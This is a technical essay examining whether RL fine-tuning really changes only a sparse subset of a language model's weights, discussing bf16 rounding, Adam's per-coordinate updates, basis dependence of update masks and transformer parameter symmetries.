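Zhu and colleagues argue that low precision amplifies a pattern already present in the updates. Their training framework, verl, does much of the optimizer's arithmetic in 32 bits, so small steps can add up if the master weights are also in 32 bits, as they normally are in mixed-precision training. If training pushed equally hard and consistently on all weights of the same size, their stored values would all eventually change. But over a third of the weights in NV-ProRL, for example, still had their original stored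 values after more than 3,000 steps. On this view, training must favour some weights over others, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the structure of the original model.

Rounding to bf16 can amplify a small difference in how far training moves two weights, so that one appears changed and the other unchanged. For example, suppose two weights both start at 0.010010, and over a whole run their 32-bit master copies rise by 0.000029 and 0.000032. In bf16, the first weight is unchanged and the second has risen by 0.000061.

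SFT produces much denser updates than RL in the same format, so bf16 can't be the whole explanation. But the comparison doesn't show that RL selects particular weights, because SFT usually uses higher learning rates, apparently 50 times higher in the comparison based on Qwen3-14B-Base. Larger steps would make the SFT update look denser even if both methods spread their changes across the weights in the same way before rounding.

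Rounding may also help create the pattern, as well as make it more visible. Zhu and colleagues found that RL updates changed more small weights than chance would predict, which they attribute to small steps changing such weights more easily in bf16. So the location of the changes depends partly on where training pushed hardest and partly on where the small weights already were. Their reply still seems right on the main point, because rounding alone can't explain why some weights near 0.01 cross the threshold in a long run and others of the same size never do.

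### What the stored changes do establish

Rounding can hide small updates, which undermines the claim that training updated only a few weights. But the bf16 models before and after training still differ only in the weights whose stored values changed. When someone runs a bf16 model, only the stored values multiply the activations, so any further movement of the master weights is missing from the file and has no effect on the outputs.

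*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* describes a system that relies on this fact to send only the changed bf16 values from the machines that train a model to the machines that generate its answers. For a model with 7 billion weights, each transfer took about 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes, and the receiving machines rebuilt the new weights bit for bit. Hu and colleagues used a similar method for 500 training steps, and the model's rewards rose in almost the same way as with full transfers.

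An auditor who has two bf16 models can therefore safely ignore the master weights, but can't use the update mask, the map of changed and unchanged weights, as a guide to which changes matter most. The direct effect of changing one weight is the size of the change times the activation that the weight multiplies, regardless of the weight's old value. Whether the change survives rounding, however, depends on its size relative to that old value. If each weight starts at the centre of its rounding interval, a change of 0.00002 disappears when the weight is 0.01, while a change of 0.000003 registers when the weight is 0.0005. The mask shows only the smaller change, even though the larger one would have had more effect given the same activation.

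The mask also depends on the number format used to store the model. In Hu and colleagues' GRPO run, about nine times as many weights changed in bf16 as in fp8, and about four times as many in fp16 as in bf16. If politeness were located in the changed weights, saving the same training run in a different format could remove most of it from the network or spread it over many more weights.

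## How does the Adam optimizer shape which weights change?

A weight's stored value changes only if training moves the weight far enough for the number format to record the difference. The optimizer determines how far each weight moves. Most developers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which can move two weights equally far even if one has a gradient a thousand times as large as the other's.

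### Two update rules

A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, rises as the weight increases. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each weight against its gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weight at step $t$, $g_t$ is its gradient estimated from a small batch of examples, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If one weight's gradient is 1,000 times as large as another's, SGD moves the first weight 1,000 times as far.

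Adam keeps two running averages for every weight:

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1} \qquad v_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1}$$

It then divides the first average by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

The first average, $m$, is called the momentum and averages recent gradients with their signs. The second, $v$, averages their squares, so $\sqrt{v}$ measures how large the gradients have been, regardless of sign. The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how fast old gradients fade. At a rate of 0.9, a gradient's contribution halves about every 7 steps, and at 0.999, about every 700. The hats mark a correction for the start of training, when both averages are still close to zero. The constant $\varepsilon$, usually 0.00000001, prevents division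 by zero.

If a weight's gradient is 0.001 at every step, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are both 0.001, so their ratio is 1 and the weight moves by the learning rate. If the gradient is 0.000001 at every step, the ratio is still almost 1, and the weight moves almost as far. The step depends much more on how consistent the gradient is than on its size. If the gradient alternates between 0.001 and −0.001, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is still 0.001 but $\hat m$ is close to zero, and each step is only about a twentieth of the learning rate.

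AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but this hardly matters here. With a learning rate of 0.000001 and a typical decay setting of 0.01, a weight shrinks by about 0.003% over 3,000 steps. A bf16 value at the centre of its rounding interval must change by at least 0.2% to round to a different value.

### How large a single step can be

Miahi and Belilovsky prove an upper limit on Adam's step in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. The proof starts by writing both averages as sums over all past steps:

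$$\hat m = \sum_i p_i\, g_i \qquad \hat v = \sum_i q_i\, g_i^2$$

The numbers $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares that step $i$ contributes, and each set of shares adds up to 1. Because $v$ forgets more slowly than $m$, it gives the newest gradient a smaller share. After many steps, the ratio $q_i/p_i$ for the newest gradient is $c = (1-\beta_2)/(1-\beta_1)$, and for all older gradients it is larger. Therefore

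$$\hat v \;\ge\; c \sum_i p_i\, g_i^2 \;\ge\; c \Big(\sum_i p_i\, g_i\Big)^2 = c\, \hat m^2$$

The second inequality holds because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. Taking square roots gives

$$|\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t| \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{c}} = \eta \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_2}}$$

With PyTorch's default decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, an Adam step can't exceed 10 times the learning rate. With rates of 0.9 and 0.95, which Miahi and Belilovsky list for the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen 2.5 models, the limit is 1.41 times the learning rate.

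A sharper calculation lowers these limits to 7.27 and 1.16 times the learning rate. To approach the higher limit, Miahi and Belilovsky had to construct a sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by a run of large ones, and the step still peaked at 6.57 times the learning rate. They argue that they expect steps in ordinary training to stay close to the learning rate, but they did not measure this.

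Steps can also be much shorter. If a weight's gradients are pure noise with a mean of zero, momentum with a decay rate of 0.9 averages out most of the noise, and the typical step is about 23% of the learning rate.

The start of training gives some indirect evidence that step size controls how many weights change. Miahi and Belilovsky raised the learning rate from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps. The share of bf16 values that stayed the same from one step to the next fell from nearly 100% to about 98%, then recovered to between 99% and 99.5%. They attribute the recovery to the two averages settling, since momentum reacts faster than $v$ while gradients are growing and temporarily makes the steps larger.

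### Dense gradients behind sparse updates

Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step of their GRPO runs. This figure hardly varied with the model or the learning rate.

Mukherjee and colleagues' 2025 paper on subnetworks, by contrast, described 72% of the weights in the PRIME run as never updated. The two accounts conflict because Miahi and Belilovsky recorded the gradients before the optimizer used them, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared saved checkpoints and treated a weight as having received no gradient if its stored value had not changed.

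But rounding can hide a weight's movement, and a stored value can change and then change back between two checkpoints. The safest reading of the 72% is that these weights showed no change at any checkpoint. It seems unlikely that PRIME had sparser gradients than the GRPO runs, since Hu and colleagues found that more than 99% of the master weights changed between transfers in all five of their RL setups.

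With Adam, the size of a gradient makes little difference to how far the weight moves, unless the gradient is so small that $\varepsilon$ dominates the denominator of the update. A count of nonzero gradients treats tiny and large gradients alike. This would be a serious problem with SGD, where a tiny gradient produces a tiny step, but it matters much less with Adam.

### Small weights change first

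At a learning rate of 0.000003, Adam typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 or less. A bf16 value tends to change when the step exceeds about 1/256 of the weight, so a single step tends to change only weights smaller than 256 × 0.000003, or about 0.00077. In five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, Miahi and Belilovsky found that 94.8% to 97.6% of the weights were larger than this, and that the median weight was 13 to 23 times as large.

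These percentages apply to steps about as large as the learning rate. The paper's main text seems to extend them to steps ten times as large, but that would raise the threshold to about 0.0077. The median weight in the five models is between 0.0098 and 0.0177, so a much larger minority of weights would fall below the threshold.

A small weight doesn't always change either. Only about 1% of the stored values change at each step, although 2.4% to 5.2% of the weights are below 0.00077 in magnitude. Miahi and Belilovsky suggest that oscillating gradients make many updates smaller, and that many master weights are near the centre of their rounding interval.

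Adam moves large and small weights by about the same amount if their gradients are equally consistent. The update mask therefore partly reflects which weights are small, regardless of what those weights do in the model.

### What adds up over a whole run

Over thousands of steps, a weight moves much farther if its gradient is consistent. In an idealised example, training lasts 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, and each master weight starts exactly at a bf16 value, as it does when developers start from a bf16 file. If a weight's gradient always has the same sign and size, the weight moves 3,000 × 0.000001 = 0.003. If the sign is random at every step, the weight typically ends up only $\sqrt{3000} \approx 55$ steps, or 0.000055, from where it started. Momentum makes the random steps shorter but also makes neighbouring steps more alike, and over a long run these two effects roughly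 cancel.

For a weight near 0.01, the random distance is close to the rounding limit, since the stored value changes after a net move of 0.00003. If the net distances follow a bell curve, the share of changed weights comes out like this:

| Size of the weight | Move needed | Changed, random signs | Changed, constant sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000038 | 94% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 58% | 100% |
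| 0.03 | 0.00006 | 27% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.00024 | almost none | 100% |

The table shows that rounding and chance together could leave about 40% of the weights near 0.01 unchanged after 3,000 steps, even if all of them were equally likely to change. It doesn't predict the outcome of any actual run, because real gradients vary in size and are neither perfectly consistent nor perfectly random. Chance also can't fully explain which weights change, because separate runs change many of the same ones.

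Even a slight consistency in the direction of a weight's steps affects how far it moves. If 52.5% of the steps go up and 47.5% go down, the surplus adds up to 150 steps over the run, nearly three times the distance the weight would typically move if its steps were random. The mask therefore partly records what training did, but only when comparing weights of similar size. Of two such weights, the one that changed is more likely to have received a consistent push, though that doesn't show what the weight does.

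Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, measured consistency directly at step 50 of an RL run and an SFT run. Both runs used Qwen3-1.7B and a learning rate of 0.000001. The researchers compared the direction of the accumulated momentum with that of the next gradient, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL.

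If this holds generally, SFT steps add up while RL steps largely cancel out, which would help explain why SFT changes more stored weights, even apart from its higher learning rates. But the measurement is a single snapshot of each method, and 0.997 is surprisingly high for gradients from different batches. A value near zero also doesn't rule out the slight drift described above, because noise would hide it at any single step.

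### Training without Adam

Miahi and Belilovsky suggest that SGD might produce updates as sparse as Adam's, or sparser, if gradients are kept small, but they didn't test this. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it in their 2026 paper by training Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems with GRPO. They compared AdamW, SGD and two optimizers that each use part of Adam's method. RMSProp divides by the gradient's typical size, as Adam does, but has no momentum, while SGD with momentum omits the division.

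For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Optimizer | Divides by gradient size | Momentum | Average score | Weights unchanged | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | yes | yes | 69.5 | 91.30% | 88% |
| RMSProp | yes | no | 71.1 | 86.47% | 85% |
| SGD with momentum | no | yes | 67.3 | 99.99% | 26% |
| SGD | no | no | 70.0 | 99.99% | 26% |

The score is an average over six math and science tests, with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens. The effective rank is the number of rank-1 pieces needed to account for 99% of an update's squared size, apparently given as a percentage of the maximum.

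AdamW changed about 700 million of the model's 8 billion weights, while SGD changed about 800,000. SGD's changes were still spread across all the layers. In a 500-step run on synthetic problems with Qwen3-1.7B, SGD again changed fewer weights, leaving 99.8% unchanged, compared with 86.7% for AdamW.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for this difference. According to the abstract, SGD changes more than 1,000 times fewer weights than AdamW, but the figure in the introduction is nearly 500 times fewer in some cases. The percentages the paper reports for individual runs imply ratios from about 80 to 870.

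Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that dividing by the gradient's size amplifies small updates that rounding would otherwise hide. The table supports this, because the two optimizers that do this division changed many weights, while the two without it changed very few.

Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 for AdamW and, in nearly all runs, 0.1 for SGD. These rates aren't directly comparable, because AdamW divides each gradient by $\sqrt{v}$ and SGD does not. In a run on programming problems, AdamW's learning rate divided by $\sqrt{v}$ was between 1 and 10 for most weights, which puts their typical gradients between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. SGD at 0.1 would move such a weight by at most 0.0000001 per step. Even if the gradient's sign never changed, that would add up to 0.000027 over the 270 steps of the mathematics runs, just short of the 0.00003 needed to change a weight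 near 0.01. Given these figures, one would expect SGD's update to be more or less as sparse as it was.

The count for SGD may also be too low. The models were in bf16, with 32-bit master weights, and Mukherjee and colleagues again used their fixed tolerance of 0.00001. That tolerance can miss changes to very small weights, which are the main changes that very short steps make.

Small differences between the optimizers' scores mean little. Two of the six tests are editions of the AIME competition with 30 questions each, so a single answer changes the score on either one by 3.3 points. Mukherjee and colleagues also describe searching for good learning rates for the other three optimizers but not for AdamW. Their results tables omit the models' scores before training, so it is hard to tell how much each optimizer improved them, though training presumably helped, since SGD did better at a learning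 rate of 0.1 than at 0.01.

Still, runs that changed very different numbers of weights reached similar scores, so learning a skill doesn't require a fixed number of weights to change. SGD also reached a similar final reward at learning rates of 0.1 and 1, and the tenfold larger steps at the higher rate would probably have changed more stored values.

Mukherjee and colleagues draw a conclusion closer to localization, that "effective reasoning capabilities may emerge from surprisingly localized changes". A defender of this view could say that SGD found the essential 0.01% of the weights, while AdamW changed those same weights and hundreds of millions of irrelevant ones. To test this, one could check whether AdamW also changed the weights that SGD changed, then restore all the other weights in the AdamW model to their original values and see whether it keeps its new skill. The paper reports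 neither test.

Another possibility is that the two models solve the problems using different internal computations. Test scores can't show whether they do, because different computations can produce the same answers. A better comparison would give both models the same problems and examine their activations layer by layer, as well as the probabilities they assign to the same answers. If the activations differed substantially, the skill would not require any single set of changes. If they were nearly the same, two very different masks would have led to the same computation, and we could learn little about that computation from either mask.

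### Why Adam depends on the axes

A model's weights define a point in a space with one axis per weight. Rotating the axes changes the point's coordinates without moving the point. SGD takes the same path whichever axes are used, but Adam doesn't, because it scales its step separately along each axis.

If two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.01 at every step, SGD lowers the first by $\eta$ and the second by $0.01\eta$, while Adam lowers both by $\eta$. Adam's update changes if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, so that each new axis is an equal mixture of the two weights. The gradient along the new axes is about 0.71 and −0.70, and Adam takes a full step along each. Together, these steps lower the first original weight by $1.41\eta$ and leave the second unchanged. Adam therefore changes both weights or only one, depending on the axes in which it divides the gradient by its typical size,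 while SGD changes the weights by the same amounts in either case.

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, tested how much this matters by rotating the gradients before passing them to AdamW, then rotating the resulting update back. A random rotation that mixed weights from the whole model slowed training by 16% for a small GPT-2 language model and by 96% for a small image-recognition transformer. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also reports that Adam trained a small GPT-2 significantly worse after a random rotation.

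Researchers call a set of axes privileged if the architecture or the training singles it out. The slowdowns suggest that Adam benefits from the axes in which a model stores its weights. This supports the subnetwork view a little, because counting changes along those axes isn't completely arbitrary. Training with Adam could also single out particular axes even where the architecture doesn't.

But the benefit doesn't seem to come from individual weights. When Maes and colleagues mixed only weights that fed into the same neuron, training was no slower, and GPT-2 improved slightly. Yet an update mask treats these weights separately, marking some as changed and others as unchanged. Another kind of rotation, computed from the gradients and renewed every 200 steps, made GPT-2 train faster than it did with the stored axes. So the stored axes are better for Adam than random ones, but they are not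 the best available.

These experiments don't show how a rotation would affect the mask after RL, because they measured how fast models learned when trained from scratch. Even with SGD, the count of changed weights would depend on the axes, because the computer would still round each stored weight separately.

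## Would the update still look sparse in another basis?

The number of matrix entries that an update changes depends on the basis, the set of axes along which one measures the matrix's input and output vectors. A ship that sails 10 kilometres due east changes one of its two coordinates on a chart whose grid runs north-south and east-west. On a chart whose grid is turned 45 degrees, the same voyage changes both, by about 7 kilometres each. Similarly, a matrix describes a linear map, a rule for turning one vector into another, and the same change to that map can alter few entries in one basis and many in another.

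### One update in two bases

Suppose a matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into an output $y = Wx$. Someone now measures the input along new axes, as $\tilde x = Qx$, and the output along other new axes, as $\tilde y = Py$. Here $P$ and $Q$ are orthogonal matrices, which rotate vectors (sometimes with a reflection) and keep their lengths the same. The transpose of such a matrix undoes the rotation. In the new coordinates, $PWQ^\top$ does the work of $W$, and an update $\Delta$ becomes

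$$\tilde\Delta = P\,\Delta\,Q^\top$$

Take a matrix with four rows and four columns, in which training changed only the weight in the second row and third column, by 0.08. Let $P$ and $Q$ both be the normalised Hadamard matrix $H$, whose entries are all 1/2 or −1/2:

$$
\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0.08&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
H = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\ 1&-1&1&-1\\ 1&1&-1&-1\\ 1&-1&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}
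$$

$$
H\Delta H^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.02&0.02&-0.02&-0.02\\ -0.02&-0.02&0.02&0.02\\ 0.02&0.02&-0.02&-0.02\\ -0.02&-0.02&0.02&0.02 \end{pmatrix}
$$

All 16 entries are now nonzero, so the update sparsity has fallen from 94% to zero. The overall size of the update is 0.08 in both versions.

The rotated update also has the same effect. For the input (1, 2, 3, 4), the original update changes the output by (0, 0.24, 0, 0). Along the new axes, this input is (5, −1, −2, 0), and the rotated update changes the output by (0.12, −0.12, 0.12, −0.12), which is the same change measured along those axes.

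In bf16 files, the sparsity would not fall to zero, because rounding would hide some of the spread-out changes. Suppose 20% of the weights in a large matrix move up or down by 0.000061, which is one bf16 step for a weight near 0.01. A rotation that mixes all the entries thoroughly would change every entry, typically by about $\sqrt{0.2} \times 0.000061 \approx 0.000027$. After rounding the rotated matrices from before and after training to bf16, about 36% of the entries near 0.01 differ. The sparsity among them is therefore 64% instead of 80%, and the unchanged entries no longer correspond to particular weights in the original file.

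Rounding can also damage two versions of the same model to very different degrees. In *GaugeQuant*, Bento and Seabra (2026) trained rotations that leave a model's output unchanged in exact arithmetic but make the model easier to store in few bits. They tested a model with half a billion weights by measuring its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In bf16, the perplexity was 9.56 with or without the rotations. Storing the weights in 4 bits raised it to 16.76 with the rotations and 27.69 without them, though this test used only about 2,000 tokens.

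### Every update is sparse in some basis

A change of basis can also make a dense update sparse. Each of the rank-1 pieces that add up to a matrix turns one input direction into one output direction. One can choose the pieces so that their input directions are all at right angles to each other, and their output directions as well. Mathematicians call these directions singular vectors and the sizes of the pieces singular values. With the singular vectors as axes, the update becomes

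$$U^\top \Delta V = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_1 & & \\ & \sigma_2 & \\ & & \ddots \end{pmatrix}$$

where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the output and input directions, and all the entries off the diagonal are zero.

Any update to a weight matrix is diagonal in its own singular basis. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but only 4,096 are on the diagonal, so every update to it is at least 99.97% sparse in that basis. This is true even of random noise or an SFT update that changed every weight. For example, a three-by-three update in which every entry is 0.01 becomes a matrix with a single nonzero entry, 0.03.

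So calling an update sparse is meaningful only if someone can justify the choice of basis without looking at the update.

Some ways of rewriting a model's weights leave its outputs exactly the same. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that if a quantity changes under such a rewriting, it is a property of how the model is written down, not of the function it computes. They apply this to measurements of activations, but the argument also applies to update sparsity.

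One objection is that training produces one specific set of weights, so facts about those weights are facts about the actual model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they think anyone who draws a more general conclusion should first show that the pattern is stable across random seeds and training runs.

Separate RL runs change many of the same weights, which partly supports the subnetwork view. But those runs start from the same model, so they share its basis. A stronger test would compare separately pretrained models. There is generally no reason to expect the weight in row 2, column 3 of a matrix to do the same job in two such models.

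### Which axes the architecture fixes

How much freedom there is to change the axes depends on the part of the transformer.

The residual stream allows any rotation, as Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved. For an MLP layer, one replaces

$$r \to Qr \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}Q^\top \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to Q\,W_{\text{out}}$$

Each layer then undoes the rotation when it reads from the stream and applies it again when it writes. The same $Q$ has to apply to the whole model, from the embeddings to the output head, because all the layers share one stream.

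Layer normalization has to be adjusted before we can rotate the basis. The RMSNorm variant divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which a rotation doesn't change, and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Because the gains act on individual entries, we move them into the matrices that come next before rotating. Original LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues move this subtraction into the matrices that come before.

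*QuaRot* (2024) relies on the same result, rotating language models so that they can run with 4-bit numbers. If the model from before RL and the model from after RL were both rotated with the same $Q$, each would behave just as it did originally, but the update between them would be much denser.

Within an attention head, the value matrix $W_V$ produces a vector for each token, the head takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes the result to the stream. Rotating all the vectors rotates their average by the same amount, so $W_O$ can undo the rotation:

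$$(W_O R^\top)(R\,W_V) = W_O W_V$$

Zhu and colleagues use this construction, with one rotation for all the heads in a layer. In many current models, several query heads share one set of values, so their parts of $W_O$ must undo the same rotation. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey of such symmetries, any invertible matrix can replace $R$ if its inverse replaces $R^\top$, and the heads can also be reordered. For given inputs and attention weights, a head's contribution to the residual stream depends only on the product $W_O W_V$, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out. Researchers can therefore compare this product before and after RL, and the result won't depend on the choice of axes inside the head.

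Queries and keys are more constrained. A head decides how much attention one token pays to another from the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. If that were all, one could apply any invertible matrix to the queries and compensate in the keys. But many current models use rotary position encoding, which groups the entries of each vector into pairs and turns every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. For a query from activation $x$ and a key from activation $z$, at positions $\tau$ apart, the score is

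$$x^\top W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K\, z$$

where $R_\tau$ turns each pair by an angle proportional to $\tau$. Suppose one replaces $W_Q$ with $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $\Lambda' W_K$. The scores stay the same for all inputs only if $\Lambda^\top R_\tau \Lambda' = R_\tau$ at every distance. At distance zero, this makes $\Lambda'$ the inverse of $\Lambda^\top$. At the other distances, $\Lambda'$ must give the same result whether it acts before or after $R_\tau$.

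Yao and colleagues show that, if rotary encoding turns each pair of entries in the queries and keys at its own speed, the only changes of basis that preserve the attention scores turn and stretch each pair separately. A head with 128 entries then has 128 free numbers, one angle and one stretch for each of its 64 pairs, compared with 16,384 without rotary encoding. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reaches the same result and finds that rotary encoding does not restrict the choice of basis for values and outputs.

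This affects how to read the bands in Zhu and colleagues' maps of changed weights. The bands run along entries of the heads' internal vectors. In the query and key matrices, a band can mix only with the band of its partner entry. In the value and output matrices, a rotation that leaves the output the same could spread the bands over the whole head.

MLP neurons allow the least freedom in choosing a basis, because the nonlinearity $f$ acts on each neuron separately. If $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero, two neurons that receive 1 and −1 output 1 and 0. The two-by-two Hadamard matrix replaces two numbers with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. Applying it after $f$ gives (0.71, 0.71), while applying it before $f$ gives (0, 1.41), which $f$ leaves unchanged. Because the results differ, putting this rotation in the matrix before $f$ and its inverse in the matrix after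 $f$ would change what the MLP computes.

Bento and Seabra ran into this problem and had to leave their MLP rotation in the model as a separate calculation, which increased the running time of the MLP layers by 3.2% to 5.1%. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) notes that neurons can still swap places, because $f$ is the same for every neuron.

MLP neurons therefore form a privileged basis, and there is some evidence that models use it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found that the activations of individual neurons in a language model predicted properties of a text better than random mixtures of neurons did.

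| Part of the model | Changes of axes that leave the output the same | Smallest unit the architecture singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | any rotation, the same throughout the model | the whole stream |
| Values and outputs | any invertible change within a head | the head |
| Queries and keys, with rotary encoding | turning and stretching each pair of entries | the pair |
| MLP neurons | reordering and, in some designs, rescaling | the neuron |

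Attention and MLP matrices either read from the residual stream or write to it, so each of their weights connects to one entry of the stream. A weight in $W_{\text{in}}$, for instance, connects an entry to a neuron. Because the entry is not a natural unit, even though the neuron is, the architecture gives no reason to treat the single weights that an update mask marks in these matrices as units.

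Counting changed neurons would be better justified than counting changed weights. If training leaves all of a neuron's input weights unchanged, they remain unchanged after the stream is rotated, because the rotation mixes weights only within the neuron's own row of $W_{\text{in}}$. But the published updates are unlikely to look sparse by this count. A neuron that reads from a stream with 4,096 entries has 4,096 input weights. If 20% of the weights changed at random positions, the chance that a given neuron had no changed input weight would be about 1 in $10^{397}$. Real changes cluster to some extent, so a few neurons might have no changed input weights, but a sparse weight update probably still changes most neurons.

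### Axes that training singles out

Training can make an axis special even where the architecture doesn't. In many transformers, a few entries of the residual stream are far larger than the others. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that removing these outlier dimensions makes models perform significantly worse.

*From Attention to Activation* (2024) traces the outliers to optimizers such as Adam, which keep running averages of the gradients along the stored axes. The outliers almost disappeared with the paper's own optimizer, OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before averaging them. So the stored axes of the residual stream are not arbitrary in a model trained with Adam, but a handful of special entries among thousands is weak evidence that every axis is meaningful.

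Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that the stored axes carry information. They ranked the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by Fisher information (how sensitive the model's answers are to each weight), then trained only the highest-ranked weights with RL and froze the rest. Training the top 0.1% achieved 85% of full training's improvement on a mathematics test, and training the top 5% achieved 99%. Random sets of the same size did substantially worse.

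This result is some evidence for the subnetwork view, because the ranking uses the axes in which the parameters are stored and doesn't depend on the update. If sensitivity were spread evenly across those axes, the ranking would probably not have beaten a random choice.

But the experiment used only one basis. A rotated model would have its own top 0.1% of entries, and training those might work just as well. Zhang and colleagues note that more than one sparse set may support learning. Like the freezing experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, their experiment restricted only which entries could change during training.

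### What happens when one rotates a layer before RL

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the positions of the weights changed by RL depend on the basis. Before RL, they altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In layer 20 they rotated the values and outputs and reordered the heads, and in layer 25 they applied only the rotation. After RL, they compared the changed positions with those from a run on the unmodified model. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others.

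They call this strong causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained model steers the updates. Geometry here means properties such as a matrix's singular values and the directions in which small changes would disrupt the model most. The experiment does rule out the rival idea that certain positions in the file tend to change regardless of what the numbers there do. The case for geometry is weaker, because the overlap could have collapsed even if RL had taught both models exactly the same thing.

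The reordering of heads in layer 20 is the simplest case. Suppose head 3 moves to the place of head 7. Adam's updates don't depend on the order of the axes, as Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, so apart from random variation between runs, Adam should make the same changes to the head in its new place. A comparison by position then matches head 3's mask with a different head's mask, and much of the overlap disappears. Moving the heads back before comparing the masks would solve this, but Zhu and colleagues don't mention such a step in their description of the experiment.

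Rotation causes the same problem, and it is harder to fix. As the Hadamard example shows, the same change to a linear map can produce very different masks in different bases. Rotation also alters which weights are small. Because small weights change most easily in bf16, this alone would put many of the updates at different positions.

The intervention moved the geometry relative to the stored axes but didn't really disrupt it. Rotating a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, and the directions in which the model is sensitive rotate with it.

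The altered layers may also have learned something different. Singh trained pairs of transformers that computed the same function at the start but had different axes inside their attention heads. Each pair stayed equivalent under plain gradient descent, apart from numerical noise, but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the products $W_Q^\top W_K$, which determine the attention scores, differed by 56% of their size. Zhu and colleagues used AdamW, so their rotation may have changed what the layers learned as well as where the changes appeared, and the mask overlap doesn't separate the two effects.

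It would be fairer to restore the original head order and compare each head's change in the product $W_O W_V$, which the rotation does not directly affect. If the changes in the altered and unmodified runs were as similar as those in two unmodified runs, RL would have made the same functional change under a different mask.

Even ordinary runs might resemble each other only weakly. Wu and colleagues compared the updates of two RL models layer by layer and found them nearly orthogonal, meaning their directions were almost unrelated. Two runs can change many of the same weights in different ways.

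The two starting models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment computed the same function, but RL changed largely different positions in the altered layers. So whichever explanation is right, the function a model computes before RL does not determine which positions RL changes.

### Features don't line up with weights

To locate politeness in a model, researchers usually look for a feature, a direction in activation space that represents a property. Changing a weight would affect only one feature if each feature had its own axis, but there are probably too many features for that. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the example of GPT-3, which has about 5 million neurons but likely encodes information about more people than that.

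*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Small networks learned to give features overlapping directions, arranged in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. This works best when few features are active at once, because overlapping features then seldom interfere. The paper cautions that it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

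The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, pointing to the corners of a triangle:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0) \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Suppose $d_1$ stands for politeness. A neuron with input weights $w$ responds to each feature by the dot product $w \cdot d$. If training raises the first weight by 0.1, the responses change by

$$0.1 \times 1 = 0.1 \qquad 0.1 \times (-0.5) = -0.05 \qquad 0.1 \times (-0.5) = -0.05$$

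Only one weight changed, but the neuron now responds differently to all three features. Changing a weight affects the response to every feature that has a component along that weight's axis. No change to the weights could have altered only the response to politeness, because the three directions add up to zero, so the changes in the three responses must also add up to zero.

In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, a feature of length 1 that points in no special direction has a component of about 1/64 along each axis. Raising one of a neuron's input weights by 0.1 therefore changes its response to almost every such feature, typically by only about 0.0016. The most direct way to make the neuron respond more strongly to just one of these features is to add a small multiple of that feature's direction to the neuron's input weights. This changes all 4,096 of them, so an update aimed at a single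 feature would look dense.

*Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) rotates the attention heads of one model to match those of another as closely as possible before transferring a skill between them. Because the axes are arbitrary, the same position in the two models' weight files could otherwise refer to unrelated directions.

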